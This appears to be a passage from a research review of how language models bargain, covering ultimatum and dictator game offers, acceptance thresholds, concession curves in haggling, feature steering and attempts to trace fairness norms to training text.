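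He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found the same softness in price haggling. They scored a deal 0 at the midpoint between the listed price and the buyer's private target, and 1 at whichever of those two prices the agent preferred. In one scenario, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50 and one unit was worth $41.50. An agent that imitated people word by word averaged −0.32, which for the television would be about $13 worse than the midpoint. People averaged −0.07, or about $3 worse.

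A second agent learned from the same dialogues, but a simple program first reduced each message to a move, such as "propose $150" or "agree". The agent learned to predict the next move, and a separate component turned its choice into a sentence. This agent averaged 0.06, slightly better than the midpoint. He and colleagues attribute the word-level agent's haste to how often phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" appear in the transcripts. Both agents learned from the same human behavior, so the word-level agent's greater readiness to concede came from predicting words. A language model can therefore concede too fast even if its training text does not recommend conceding.

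He et al. also trained agents with rewards for particular outcomes. Agents rewarded for their own gain learned to hold out for their full target price. They got it in the deals they closed, but they closed only 22–31% of negotiations, compared with 91% between people. Another reward penalized any gap between the two sides' gains, and the move-level agent trained on it aimed for the midpoint. With human partners, though, it got less than half (−0.28) and ended up further from an equal outcome than the move-level agent that had only imitated people. It had trained against a simulated partner, and real people seem to have taken advantage of it.

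These networks were tiny by current standards and learned to bargain only from their transcripts, although the price-haggling agents started with numerical word representations learned from other text. A modern base model was also trained on arguments about fairness, negotiation manuals and much else, which may correct some of these faults, but it still learns by predicting words.

### Finding a norm inside a model

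Zhang and colleagues' work on altruism shows how researchers can look for a fairness norm in a model's internal activity. While a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is hard to interpret because many signals overlap in it. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and many have a recognizable meaning.

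The method started from the prompts that differed only in the words "generous" and "selfish". If h is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, the contrast in a given layer is

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish),

and the score of feature i is δ · dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The score is large when the contrast points along that feature. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with eight variations, which changed the sum or replaced the adjectives with words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features whose score had the same sign every time, and chose the top 2,048 out of more than eight million. Most of these were in the middle layers.

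To get an idea of what each feature represents, they listed the ten tokens it made most probable. Some features promoted "split", "equal" or "50", and others promoted "zero" or "minimal". About two thirds of the features that matched either group of keywords matched the self-interested group, "zero" or "minimal".

They then changed the features to see whether the offers moved. In one test the model read the "generous" prompt while the researchers overwrote selected features with their values from the "selfish" prompt. Overwriting 328 features that were more active on multi-step reasoning tasks than on quick judgments cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. A random set of the same size, taken from the candidates that had not clearly fitted either group, cut it by 0.6. In a second test they combined features into a single direction f and added a multiple of it to the model's activity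 under the neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf.

Gifts moved toward half when α was positive and toward zero when it was negative. The same direction also changed the model's behavior in other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that triples on the way and the recipient may return some, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1.

This is good evidence that the features help cause the offers, but it is less clear that they represent a norm. The keyword list for fairness included the tokens "50", "40" and "60", and the one for self-interest included "0", so some features may just favor certain numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and steering changed the answers very little. But the correct answers were 1, 5 and 7, and a feature that favors "50" when money is being divided might not affect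 those answers.

A game that changes the size of the gift before the recipient gets it would be a better test. If each dollar given becomes $4, giving $20 out of $100 leaves both players with the same amount. If each dollar becomes 25 cents, giving $80 does. A norm of equal outcomes should move gifts toward those two amounts, while a preference for the number 50 should move them toward $50 in both games. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions and report that positive steering raised the gifts, but an increase alone does not show which explanation is right.

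None of these tests shows which text created the features, because they examine a finished model and many training sets could have produced the same internal directions. Novels, product reviews, sermons and economics papers all contrast generous people with selfish ones, and any of them could have taught the model the distinction the method detects. Post-training could also have contributed, since the model had already been through it. Marks and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, so many such features probably date from pretraining. Repeating the experiment on the base version of Llama would test this directly, but the result would identify only the training stage, not the documents.

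Researchers could also search the training data for passages that strongly activate the model's fairness features. If most of these were divorce advice, that would suggest that such advice helped form the features. But a feature can respond to text that had no part in forming it, just as someone who learned about fairness at home can recognize it in a contract.

### Tracing an offer to documents

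Tracing an offer to its sources means asking how the offer would change if certain documents had not been in the training data. Influence estimates try to answer this without retraining. For any text, one can compute the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that text more probable. Call this direction g. A small training step of size η on a document then changes the probability of an offer by approximately

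change in log P(offer) ≈ η × g(offer) · g(document).

If the two directions agree, the document makes the offer more likely. The estimate is rough because it covers a single step, and the same document may have a different effect at other points in training. The method also suits rare facts better than common norms. A model may have learned an obscure date from a handful of pages, but thousands of documents each push it slightly toward equal splits, so a list of the ten most influential ones would explain very little. For bargaining, it would make more sense to add up the influence of whole text types, such as all advice columns or all economics papers.

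Searching the corpus takes fewer resources. The researcher counts how often certain words occur together in the training data and checks whether the counts predict the model's behavior. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tried this for preferences among news sources in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings largely agreed. Khan and colleagues then counted how often each outlet's name appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used pretraining corpora.

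The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. One likely reason is that the counts include criticism as well as praise, since an article attacking an outlet's journalistic standards also contains the phrase. The corpora may also differ from these models' training data. Khan and colleagues do not determine what causes the preferences.

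A similar count for bargaining would have the same problem. "Fifty-fifty" appears in advice to share equally, but also in complaints by people who did most of the work and had to split the proceeds. The researcher would have to classify what each passage recommends, then check whether the model's offers follow the recommendations in text resembling the prompt. The Olmo models would suit this test because their training data is public. Neither existing study connects a division of money to training documents, because Khan and colleagues did not study offers and Zhang and colleagues did not examine training text.

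The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspected text and compare the two versions. In the invented example, removing all everyday advice leaves haggling and game theory with weights of two thirds and one third, and the probability of an equal split under the everyday prompt falls from 0.63 to about 0.23. The drop would probably be smaller with a real corpus, because the same norm also appears in fiction, forum posts and children's books. Even if the offer hardly changed, the removed text could still have taught the norm, because the remaining text might teach it equally well. To measure how much a norm depends on one kind of text, researchers would need to remove several kinds separately and together, with another training run for each combination.

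## Default splits and acceptance thresholds in current models

Default splits vary more across language models than across human societies. In the 15 small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, average ultimatum game offers ran from 26% to 58% of the sum. In the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, they ran from 7.5% to 67.9%, and the lowest share a model would accept ran from 0.2% to 46.7%.

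### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig used four sums, from $10 to $10,000, and four pairings of players. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other side was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times, each in a fresh conversation, and dropped answers that were incomplete or did not add up. They used separate prompts to ask for the lowest share worth accepting. The table gives the averages over all sums and pairings.

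| Model | Average offer | Average acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

A single average describes few of these models, because their offers vary fairly regularly with the sum and the players. The larger Llama's average of 44.1% is close to the human figure of about 40%, but it combines offers of nearly everything to another AI with advice to users to give away about a fifth. The DeepSeek model offered a person about half at every stake. Facing another AI, it offered about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000 when it played for itself, and 10% of any sum when it advised a user. Gemma's advice to a user facing an AI rose from almost nothing at $10 to about 86% at $10,000. These figures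 come from Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, which accounts for 84–94% of the variation in four of the models' offers but much less for GPT-5 mini and Mistral.

Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. For the smaller Llama, each tenfold increase in the sum cut the share by about 13 percentage points. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the share people offered fell by less than 6 points over a far wider range of sums.

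The DeepSeek model, GPT-5 mini and both Llamas offered less when advising a user than when playing for themselves. An accommodating assistant that is careful with its user's money would behave like this. However, only the advice prompts opened with a request for help with "an economic problem". Those words make economics text a more likely continuation, so they may explain part of the drop.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock Mode", named after the logical *Star Trek* character, the model offers little and accepts little, in line with backward induction. In "Human Mode", it offers about half and refuses low offers. In "Altruistic Mode", it gives away well over half. One model can show all three patterns. For example, the smaller Llama usually demanded at least half but accepted far less when it played for itself against another AI.

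Spock Mode earns less than the maximum possible against people. To estimate the losses, Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person accepts only offers of 25% or more, so a proposer can keep at most $75 of $100. A proposer who offers $50 loses a third of that maximum, and one who offers $10 loses all of it. GPT-5 mini's advice to users facing a person lost about 92% of the maximum and Gemma's lost all of it, because the offers they recommended were nearly always too low. The DeepSeek model's advice, which was close to an even split, lost 31%.

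Araujo and Uhlig take such losses as further evidence that training for politeness has gone too far. They may be right about the larger Llama, which lost about 96% when it played for itself, but politeness cannot explain the losses from stingy offers.

### What the stated reasons can show

Araujo and Uhlig's answer format put the reason before the offer, so the reason could influence the offer. The reason may still leave out most of what made the offer probable.

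The most common reason in the generous answers was the risk of rejection. Mistral, advising a user who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 of $10 and offering $9 to make a non-zero result more likely. This is a poor argument for a hyper-fair offer because no responder in the Fehr–Schmidt model refuses an equal split. Raising the offer from $5 to $9 therefore costs the proposer $4 and reduces the risk of rejection little, if at all. "Fairness" also appeared among the reasons for offers that changed with the sum or the opponent, mostly as a way of getting the offer accepted.

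Some of the models' reasons contained errors in game theory. One error was describing the game as zero-sum, although both players lose if the responder refuses. Another was recommending tit-for-tat in a game with a single round. Araujo and Uhlig also object to the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. That claim is defensible because any split can be a Nash equilibrium outcome, but for the same reason it gives a proposer no grounds for choosing that split.

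GPT-5 mini's stated reason was typically a correct backward induction that ended in an offer of 1%. Such passages show that the prompt elicited economics text, but not whether the model would have made the same offer without writing them. Testing that would require a second run in which the model gives only the number.

### Offers with and without a veto

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models' ultimatum offers with their dictator gifts. The instructions came from a 2011 experiment in which Andersen and colleagues had people in villages in Northeast India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees and told each model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. They collected 150 answers per condition. The table averages their results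 over the five sums.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% |
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% |

(The appendix gives the identifiers of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 for the models that the paper calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so two of these names may be wrong.)

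The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the largest sum. The other five offered less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to understand the strategic difference between the games.

A model might also offer less in the ultimatum game because it follows the advice in its prompt, and the ultimatum prompt contains a more forceful argument for low offers. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so the original instructions urged proposers to offer as little as possible. The ultimatum version has a full paragraph arguing that a responder should accept any positive amount and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator version makes a similar recommendation in two sentences.

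The wording also affects the comparison with humans. Andersen and colleagues' participants offered 19% on average, half the usual figure. GPT-5.1's 45% looks normal beside most ultimatum experiments but is more than twice what people offered after reading the same text. The prompts also told the models to respond as if they were human, so the models' offers are not strictly default splits.

### Matching one human figure and missing the other

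Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found in 2022 that a large language model reproduced human acceptance rates in the ultimatum game, but smaller ones did not. Later comparisons are less favorable. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. In one of them, Mei and colleagues compared GPT models with 88,595 people who had used MobLab, a platform for economics games, and called the models' average behavior "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". An average over several games can hide a large difference from human behavior in one of them, so the offers and the thresholds need separate checks.

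Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared four models with Mei and colleagues' human data. They collected 100 valid answers per game from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, a small Llama and a small Qwen. As proposers, only Qwen offered significantly more than people did. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek-V3 would accept significantly lower offers than people would. GPT-4o's offers were statistically close to human offers, but it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, as backward induction predicts.

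GPT-4o nevertheless passed a statistical version of the Turing test in every game. The test repeatedly draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, and checks which is more common among people. A model that always gave the most common human answer would never lose, even though no human group is that uniform. Wang and colleagues also measured the spread of the answers, which was 0.231 for people and 0.218 for the small Llama, but only 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3.

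The same pattern appears in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with MobLab players. It used the Wasserstein distance, which in these games is the average number of dollars a model's answers would have to move to match the human distribution.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Acceptance threshold |
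|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Centaur-70B | 26.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were fairly close to people as proposers but very far from them as responders. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had the same threshold distance as Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32.4, which suggests that all three gave the same single answer every time. If that answer was $1, as GPT-4o's was, the average human threshold was about $33, which is plausible. All nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 25.8 in the dictator game, presumably because they always gave $50.

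DeepSeek V3.2 did better than most of the other models on all three measures. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had the lowest threshold distance of all 20 models and the second-lowest offer distance, but it did no better than most in the dictator game. Training on human choices therefore doesn't guarantee human-like answers in every game.

Some small open models also offer more than people do, and others offer less. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open models. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and most were near half. Only one model's offers fell reliably within 5 points of the human 40%, and no model's dictator gifts fell within 5 points of the human 28%.

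### A combination rarely found in people

GPT-4o's answers in Wang and colleagues' study show why these defaults are hard to explain as copies of human conduct. It gave $50 as dictator and would accept $1 as responder. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator who gives half must have a b of at least 0.5, meaning a strong dislike of being ahead. A responder who accepts 1% must have

a/(1 + 2a) ≤ 0.01, so a ≤ 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01.

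That responder hardly minds being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A few people may be exceptions, but a model that imitated the average person would not combine a very strong dislike of being ahead with almost no dislike of being behind.

Hyper-fair offers pose a similar problem. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, nobody gives away more than half, because doing so leaves the proposer with less money than an even split would and less than the other player. Some real people do, including the roughly 5% of dictator-game players who give everything and some Au and Gnau proposers. They are too rare to explain an average offer of 62% or 68%.

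A model that copied what people write, rather than what they do, should make high offers and set a high acceptance threshold. Mistral and the smaller Llama fit this description better than the other models in Araujo and Uhlig's study, although even advice columns rarely recommend giving a stranger two thirds. An acceptance threshold of $1 is far too low to fit it.

A mixture of texts could still produce GPT-4o's combination if the model draws on different kinds of text for the two roles. A request to divide $100 resembles everyday advice about sharing. A request for the minimum acceptable amount is unusual outside economics, so the model may give the textbook answer, which is any positive amount. If so, the threshold should rise when the same question is asked in everyday language, such as in a dispute between two friends over a lottery prize. If the low threshold instead comes from later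 training to avoid conflict, the model should accept a poor offer in either wording. These comparisons do not include such a test, so they do not show whether the low thresholds come from textbooks or from later training.

### Testing for recall of published experiments

Some models draw on the experimental literature. Polachek and colleagues print two of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. In one, the model wrote "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally", put typical offers at 30–40%, added that people often reject offers below 20%, and chose to offer 5 rupees out of 20. In the other, it gave the typical range as 30–50%, 40–50% and 30–40% at different points. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer in the study was still one rupee, so the recalled figures were part of its reasoning but did not determine its answer.

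The Indian experiment also tests recall, because Polachek and colleagues reused instructions from a well-known paper almost word for word. A model that had memorized that paper's results should have offered about 24% of the smallest sum and steadily less of larger ones, down to 12% of 20,000 rupees. None of the ten models followed this pattern. Opus 4.1's average offer was close to the human average, but it offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14% as the sum rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offered share fell with every increase, but it started at 6%. Initial wealth did not significantly change people's offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when given some. These results are evidence against the models having memorized this paper, though they could still have a general impression of the literature.

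Huang and colleagues found that many models describe human behavior more accurately than they match it in their own play. They had each model play the games and also asked it to describe how a whole population would choose. Averaged over nine game settings, the distance from human behavior fell from 24.9 in play to 6.5 in the descriptions for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5 and from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gap arises because a model that always gives one answer cannot match a varied population. But if these models do always give $50 as dictators, they also miss the human average, which is much lower.

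Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in the ultimatum game to test whether models were recalling thresholds from published experiments. In one version, the players divide 100 points, but the responder gets 40 for refusing. A responder who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the published threshold of about a third or less would still accept 35. Bin Tareaf showed each model a fixed list of offers between 10 and 50 points, with twenty games per offer. If each model had responded only to its own typical proposals, most would never have faced an offer between 30 and 40, where the two rules lead to different decisions.

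The change in the threshold can also distinguish a fairness norm from both self-interest and recall. Suppose a responder has a = 1 and b = 0.25, and the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. Refusing gives the responder 40 points, which is 40 more than the proposer gets, so it is worth 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30. Accepting an offer of s points is worth s − (100 − 2s), or 3s − 100. The responder accepts when this is at least 30, which requires an offer of about 43 points.

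| Responder | Threshold in the usual game | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 40 |
| Fairness-minded (a = 1, b = 0.25) | 33 | 43 |
| Repeating published results | about 20–33 | about 20–33 |

Of the twelve models, only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model with reasoning training, set its threshold where the new payoff required. It refused offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 25 to 33. Two moved their thresholds in the wrong direction, three did not change them, and three had no threshold in either version.

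The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, accepted every offer in the usual game but refused offers up to 30 in the altered one. It accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it 7 and 3 points more. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized boundary, because it is close to the human threshold of about a third. But memorization would not explain why the boundary was missing from the usual game, where recall should be easiest. A responder that doesn't mind being behind but dislikes being ahead (a = 0, b = 0.2) would make the same choices, since refusing would be worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to it. GPT-4o's answers show the same odd combination. Raising the reward for refusing to 60 points could distinguish the two explanations, because this responder's threshold would rise to 48, while a memorized boundary would stay near a third.

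Recall is less likely to explain a model's choices in less familiar games. In the 11–20 money request game, each of two players asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 points, but 19 is better against someone who asks for 20, 18 is better against 19, and so on. The most common human choice is 17, three steps down from 20. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Qwen3-32B's choices were on average about half a point from the human distribution, the median model's were 2 points away, and Qwen3-4B's were nearly 6. The human results were published in 2012, so a close match could still be recall. Qwen3-32B also did not match people closely in bargaining, where it offered 49% and accepted every offer.

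### How stable a default is

Einwiller and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed near an even split in the dictator game under almost any wording, even when they divided liters of water or kilograms of rice instead of money. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half, while Qwen more often kept the larger share. Gemini's gifts also changed sharply between prompts that the researchers had written to be neutral, so a study with a single prompt could have reported almost any default for it.

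Polachek and colleagues changed models' ultimatum offers by repeating one instruction. Their first prompt opened with an instruction to respond as a human would, and their second repeated it near the end. According to their regression, the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 percentage points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7, to 30% in every run. The repeated instruction added no information about the game, but it came after the paragraph that recommends a minimal offer and may have weakened that advice.

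Answers also changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and game when Wang and colleagues replaced the free choice of a number with a list of 21 options. Some of these changes were unavoidable, because a list in steps of $5 has no $1 option for a model that always picks $1. Giving the model a persona, such as an age or an occupation, changed the answers in 36% of comparisons overall and in 52% of those about acceptance thresholds. Thresholds therefore seem less stable than most of the other choices.

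Bin Tareaf separated changes that add or remove content from changes that only alter its presentation. In the repeated games, which had enough runs for a statistical test, content changes shifted behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons and presentation changes in 8 of 71. Presentation alone usually made no detectable difference, but the exceptions were large. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

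Direct instructions do not always override a default either. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to play an ultimatum game of up to five rounds as greedy, fair or selfless characters. The models almost always chose a strategy that matched the character. The researchers expected greedy proposers to get at least 70% and selfless ones at most 30%, but the actual shares were less extreme. They suspect that training on human preferences holds models back from extremes, though they did not test models without that training.

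Researchers usually choose wording that resembles an experiment. The basic dictator prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, begins "Standard allocation experiment" and calls the recipient an anonymous participant. A default measured this way may be weak evidence of how a model would behave when helping two flatmates divide a deposit. It would be more useful to report the range of offers across many wordings and settings, including some that do not resemble an experiment.

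Defaults can also change from one model version to the next. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game where two players take turns taking or passing, and found that each model's behavior was stable across types of prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano took at almost every opportunity, while GPT-5.1 always passed when the rules gave each player half at the end. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have corrected its later models for sycophancy. Nano is also a much smaller model, so size could explain part of the difference.

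## Concession patterns in repeated haggling

In haggling, a model offers a price and, if the other side refuses, has to choose how much to concede. Two models that offer the same split in a one-shot game can therefore end a negotiation at very different prices.

### Measuring concessions

A bargainer's opening anchor is the first price it names. Concession size is how much its price changes from one offer to the next, and concession timing is when those changes happen. A bargainer is rigid if its price barely changes for most of the negotiation.

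Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the round and y is the price offered. The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1, so y stays between d − b and d + b. The parameter a sets how quickly the price changes and is negative when the price falls, while c sets when most of the change happens. The curve suits a bargainer who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again.

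Two summary numbers come from the fitted curve. Burstiness, the peak speed of concession, is

τ = |a_scaled| × b_scaled,

where the scaling puts each value between 0 and 1 relative to all the negotiations in the dataset. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of rounds. The term 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which the price moves fastest. An index near 1 means that nearly all the movement came in one short burst, and an index near 0 means steady movement throughout.

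Suppose a seller of a used bicycle asks for $110, $108, $101, $87, $80 and finally $78. A curve with d = 94, b = 16, a = −1 and c = −3.5 matches these prices to the nearest dollar. The opening anchor is $110, the largest concession is $14, and the CRI is 1 − 1.32/6 = 0.78. Another seller asks for $110, $104, $98, $90, $84 and $78. The curve for these prices has the same d but a = −0.25 and b = 29, so the CRI is 1 − 1.32/1.5 = 0.12. If |a| ran from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 40 across the dataset, τ would be 0.20 for the first seller and 0.09 for the second.

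Both sellers gave up $32, so the index measures the timing of concessions rather than their total size. Shah and colleagues also describe rigidity as the share of turns in which a bargainer repeats an offer or refuses to concede. By that definition, both sellers would score zero because they lowered the price every time.

### People and four small models selling a house

Shah and colleagues compared four small OpenAI models with people in a single scenario, the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, so the zone of possible agreement is $10,000 wide. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times. The human negotiations came from a 2023 dataset by Heddaya and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues do not state how many they used. The table gives medians for negotiations in ordinary language,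 with prices in thousands of dollars.

| Bargainer | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.008 | 0.58 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 228.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 226.3 |

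Human anchors were near the middle of the zone, while the model buyers' anchors were at the seller's floor. The paper describes these anchors as initial offers in one place and as d, the center of the fitted curve, in another. The second reading seems more likely, because if human buyers had opened at $230,500 and sellers at $229,500, they would have had nothing to haggle over.

The model buyers had no need to work out the seller's floor themselves. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a follow-up experiment, give $225,000 as the buyer's target price, so a buyer that keeps returning to that figure may be following instructions.

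As the buyer, GPT-4.1-mini moved in small, even steps and paid $225,000, the best price available to it. The seller, played by the same model, gave up the whole $10,000. These results count against Shah and colleagues' interpretation of the buyer's CRI of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance. Model sellers timed their concessions fairly similarly to people, so models and people differ in rigidity mainly as buyers.

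When the two sides could exchange only numbers, each model's median price stayed within $500 of its earlier value, and GPT-4.1-mini's buyer still had a CRI of just 0.04. He et al. attributed the haste of their early word-by-word agent to common phrases such as "deal". Such phrases cannot explain much here, because removing the conversation changed so little.

In the follow-up, Shah and colleagues gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker position, for example by telling the buyer that a growing family needed a house soon. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. As expected, a weak buyer paid more than a strong one, by $3,800. The paper has no human results for these scenarios, so it doesn't show how much better people would have adapted.

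Results from one house with a narrow bargaining zone provide weak support for general claims about haggling. Concessions may also depend on language, as a later section discusses for Korean and English. Negotiations lasted only five or six rounds on average, which leaves very few offers for fitting a four-parameter curve. Because each model negotiated only with itself, a low price could reflect a tough buyer or a soft seller.

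### Similar gains from different trades

A trading game with real payments gives a firmer comparison because its human sample is known. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. Players take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, for nine proposals in all. If both of the other players accept an offer, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

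The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games and made 1,296 proposals. Each person received the gains from one of their two games as a bonus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, then played from the same starting positions in groups of identical models.

Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off. With three colors, people achieved 59% of it and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini achieved 42–45% across the versions of the game. A program written to maximize its own expected gain reached 74–80%, even though other players often rejected its proposals.

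People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The models' proposals gained the proposer little and more often resulted in a loss, and some offered as many as five chips for one. Other copies of the model accepted most proposals.

A lopsided trade can produce the same total gain as a more even one, so groups with similar totals can have bargained very differently. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 90 cents, its owner values it at 20 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents each. If the first player gives one green chip for the blue one, that player gains 40 cents and the owner gains 30 cents. If the first player gives five, that player loses $1.60 and the owner gains $2.30. The total gain is 70 cents in both cases.

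The human trades suggest that people judged fairness by the number of chips exchanged, which everyone can see, rather than by gains, which depend on private values. A one-for-one trade can earn the two sides quite different amounts of money. It is also easy to work out, and people did not report more mental effort when the game had more colors, so some of the apparent fairness may be a convenient rule of thumb.

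The models' readiness to trade also hurt them later in the game, because they often gave away chips early and then could not accept a better offer. Prompting the model to generate several proposals and choose among them did not substantially improve the results.

### Moves that people rarely make

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Aghazada et al., 2025) includes a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini is buying a bicycle. The model offered $350, and the seller refused and asked for $375. The model then lowered its offer to $340, whereas a human buyer would normally raise the bid or stand firm. The two sides still reached a deal.

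A concession formula from Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, shows how odd this move is. It divides each increase in the bid by the room the buyer has left:

concession rate = (new bid − old bid)/(buyer's limit − old bid).

The benchmark sets the buyer's limit for this bicycle at $400, so the rate is (340 − 350)/(400 − 350) = −0.2. A person might lower a bid deliberately to punish a seller for refusing. But the model's written reasoning described $375 as above its maximum budget, which suggests that it had lost track of the $400 limit.

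*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) reports another reversal, in which a buyer went from $480 to $475 to $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal. Such reversals appeared especially in smaller models. Neither paper counts them, so it is unclear how common they are. Some benchmarks cannot detect them because their rules forbid bargainers from withdrawing a concession.

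Several sellers in Shah and colleagues' study made the more costly mistake of often revealing their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A buyer who learns that price has little reason to offer more.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models are better at protecting their own interests, but not necessarily more like people. Bergemann and colleagues had five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, play both roles against one another in 15,000 negotiations. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions and closed 95.6% of the deals in which a zone of agreement existed.

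Gemini 2.5 Flash was the softest buyer, giving up an average of 67% of its remaining room per round, compared with 47% for o3. After three rounds at those rates, a buyer would have conceded 96% or 85% of its initial room, respectively. Despite these concessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the fewest deals of any buyer, and when it did reach a deal, it won only 24.3% of the available gain. The models were all prompted to open aggressively and taper their concessions, so these patterns do not purely reflect their default behavior.

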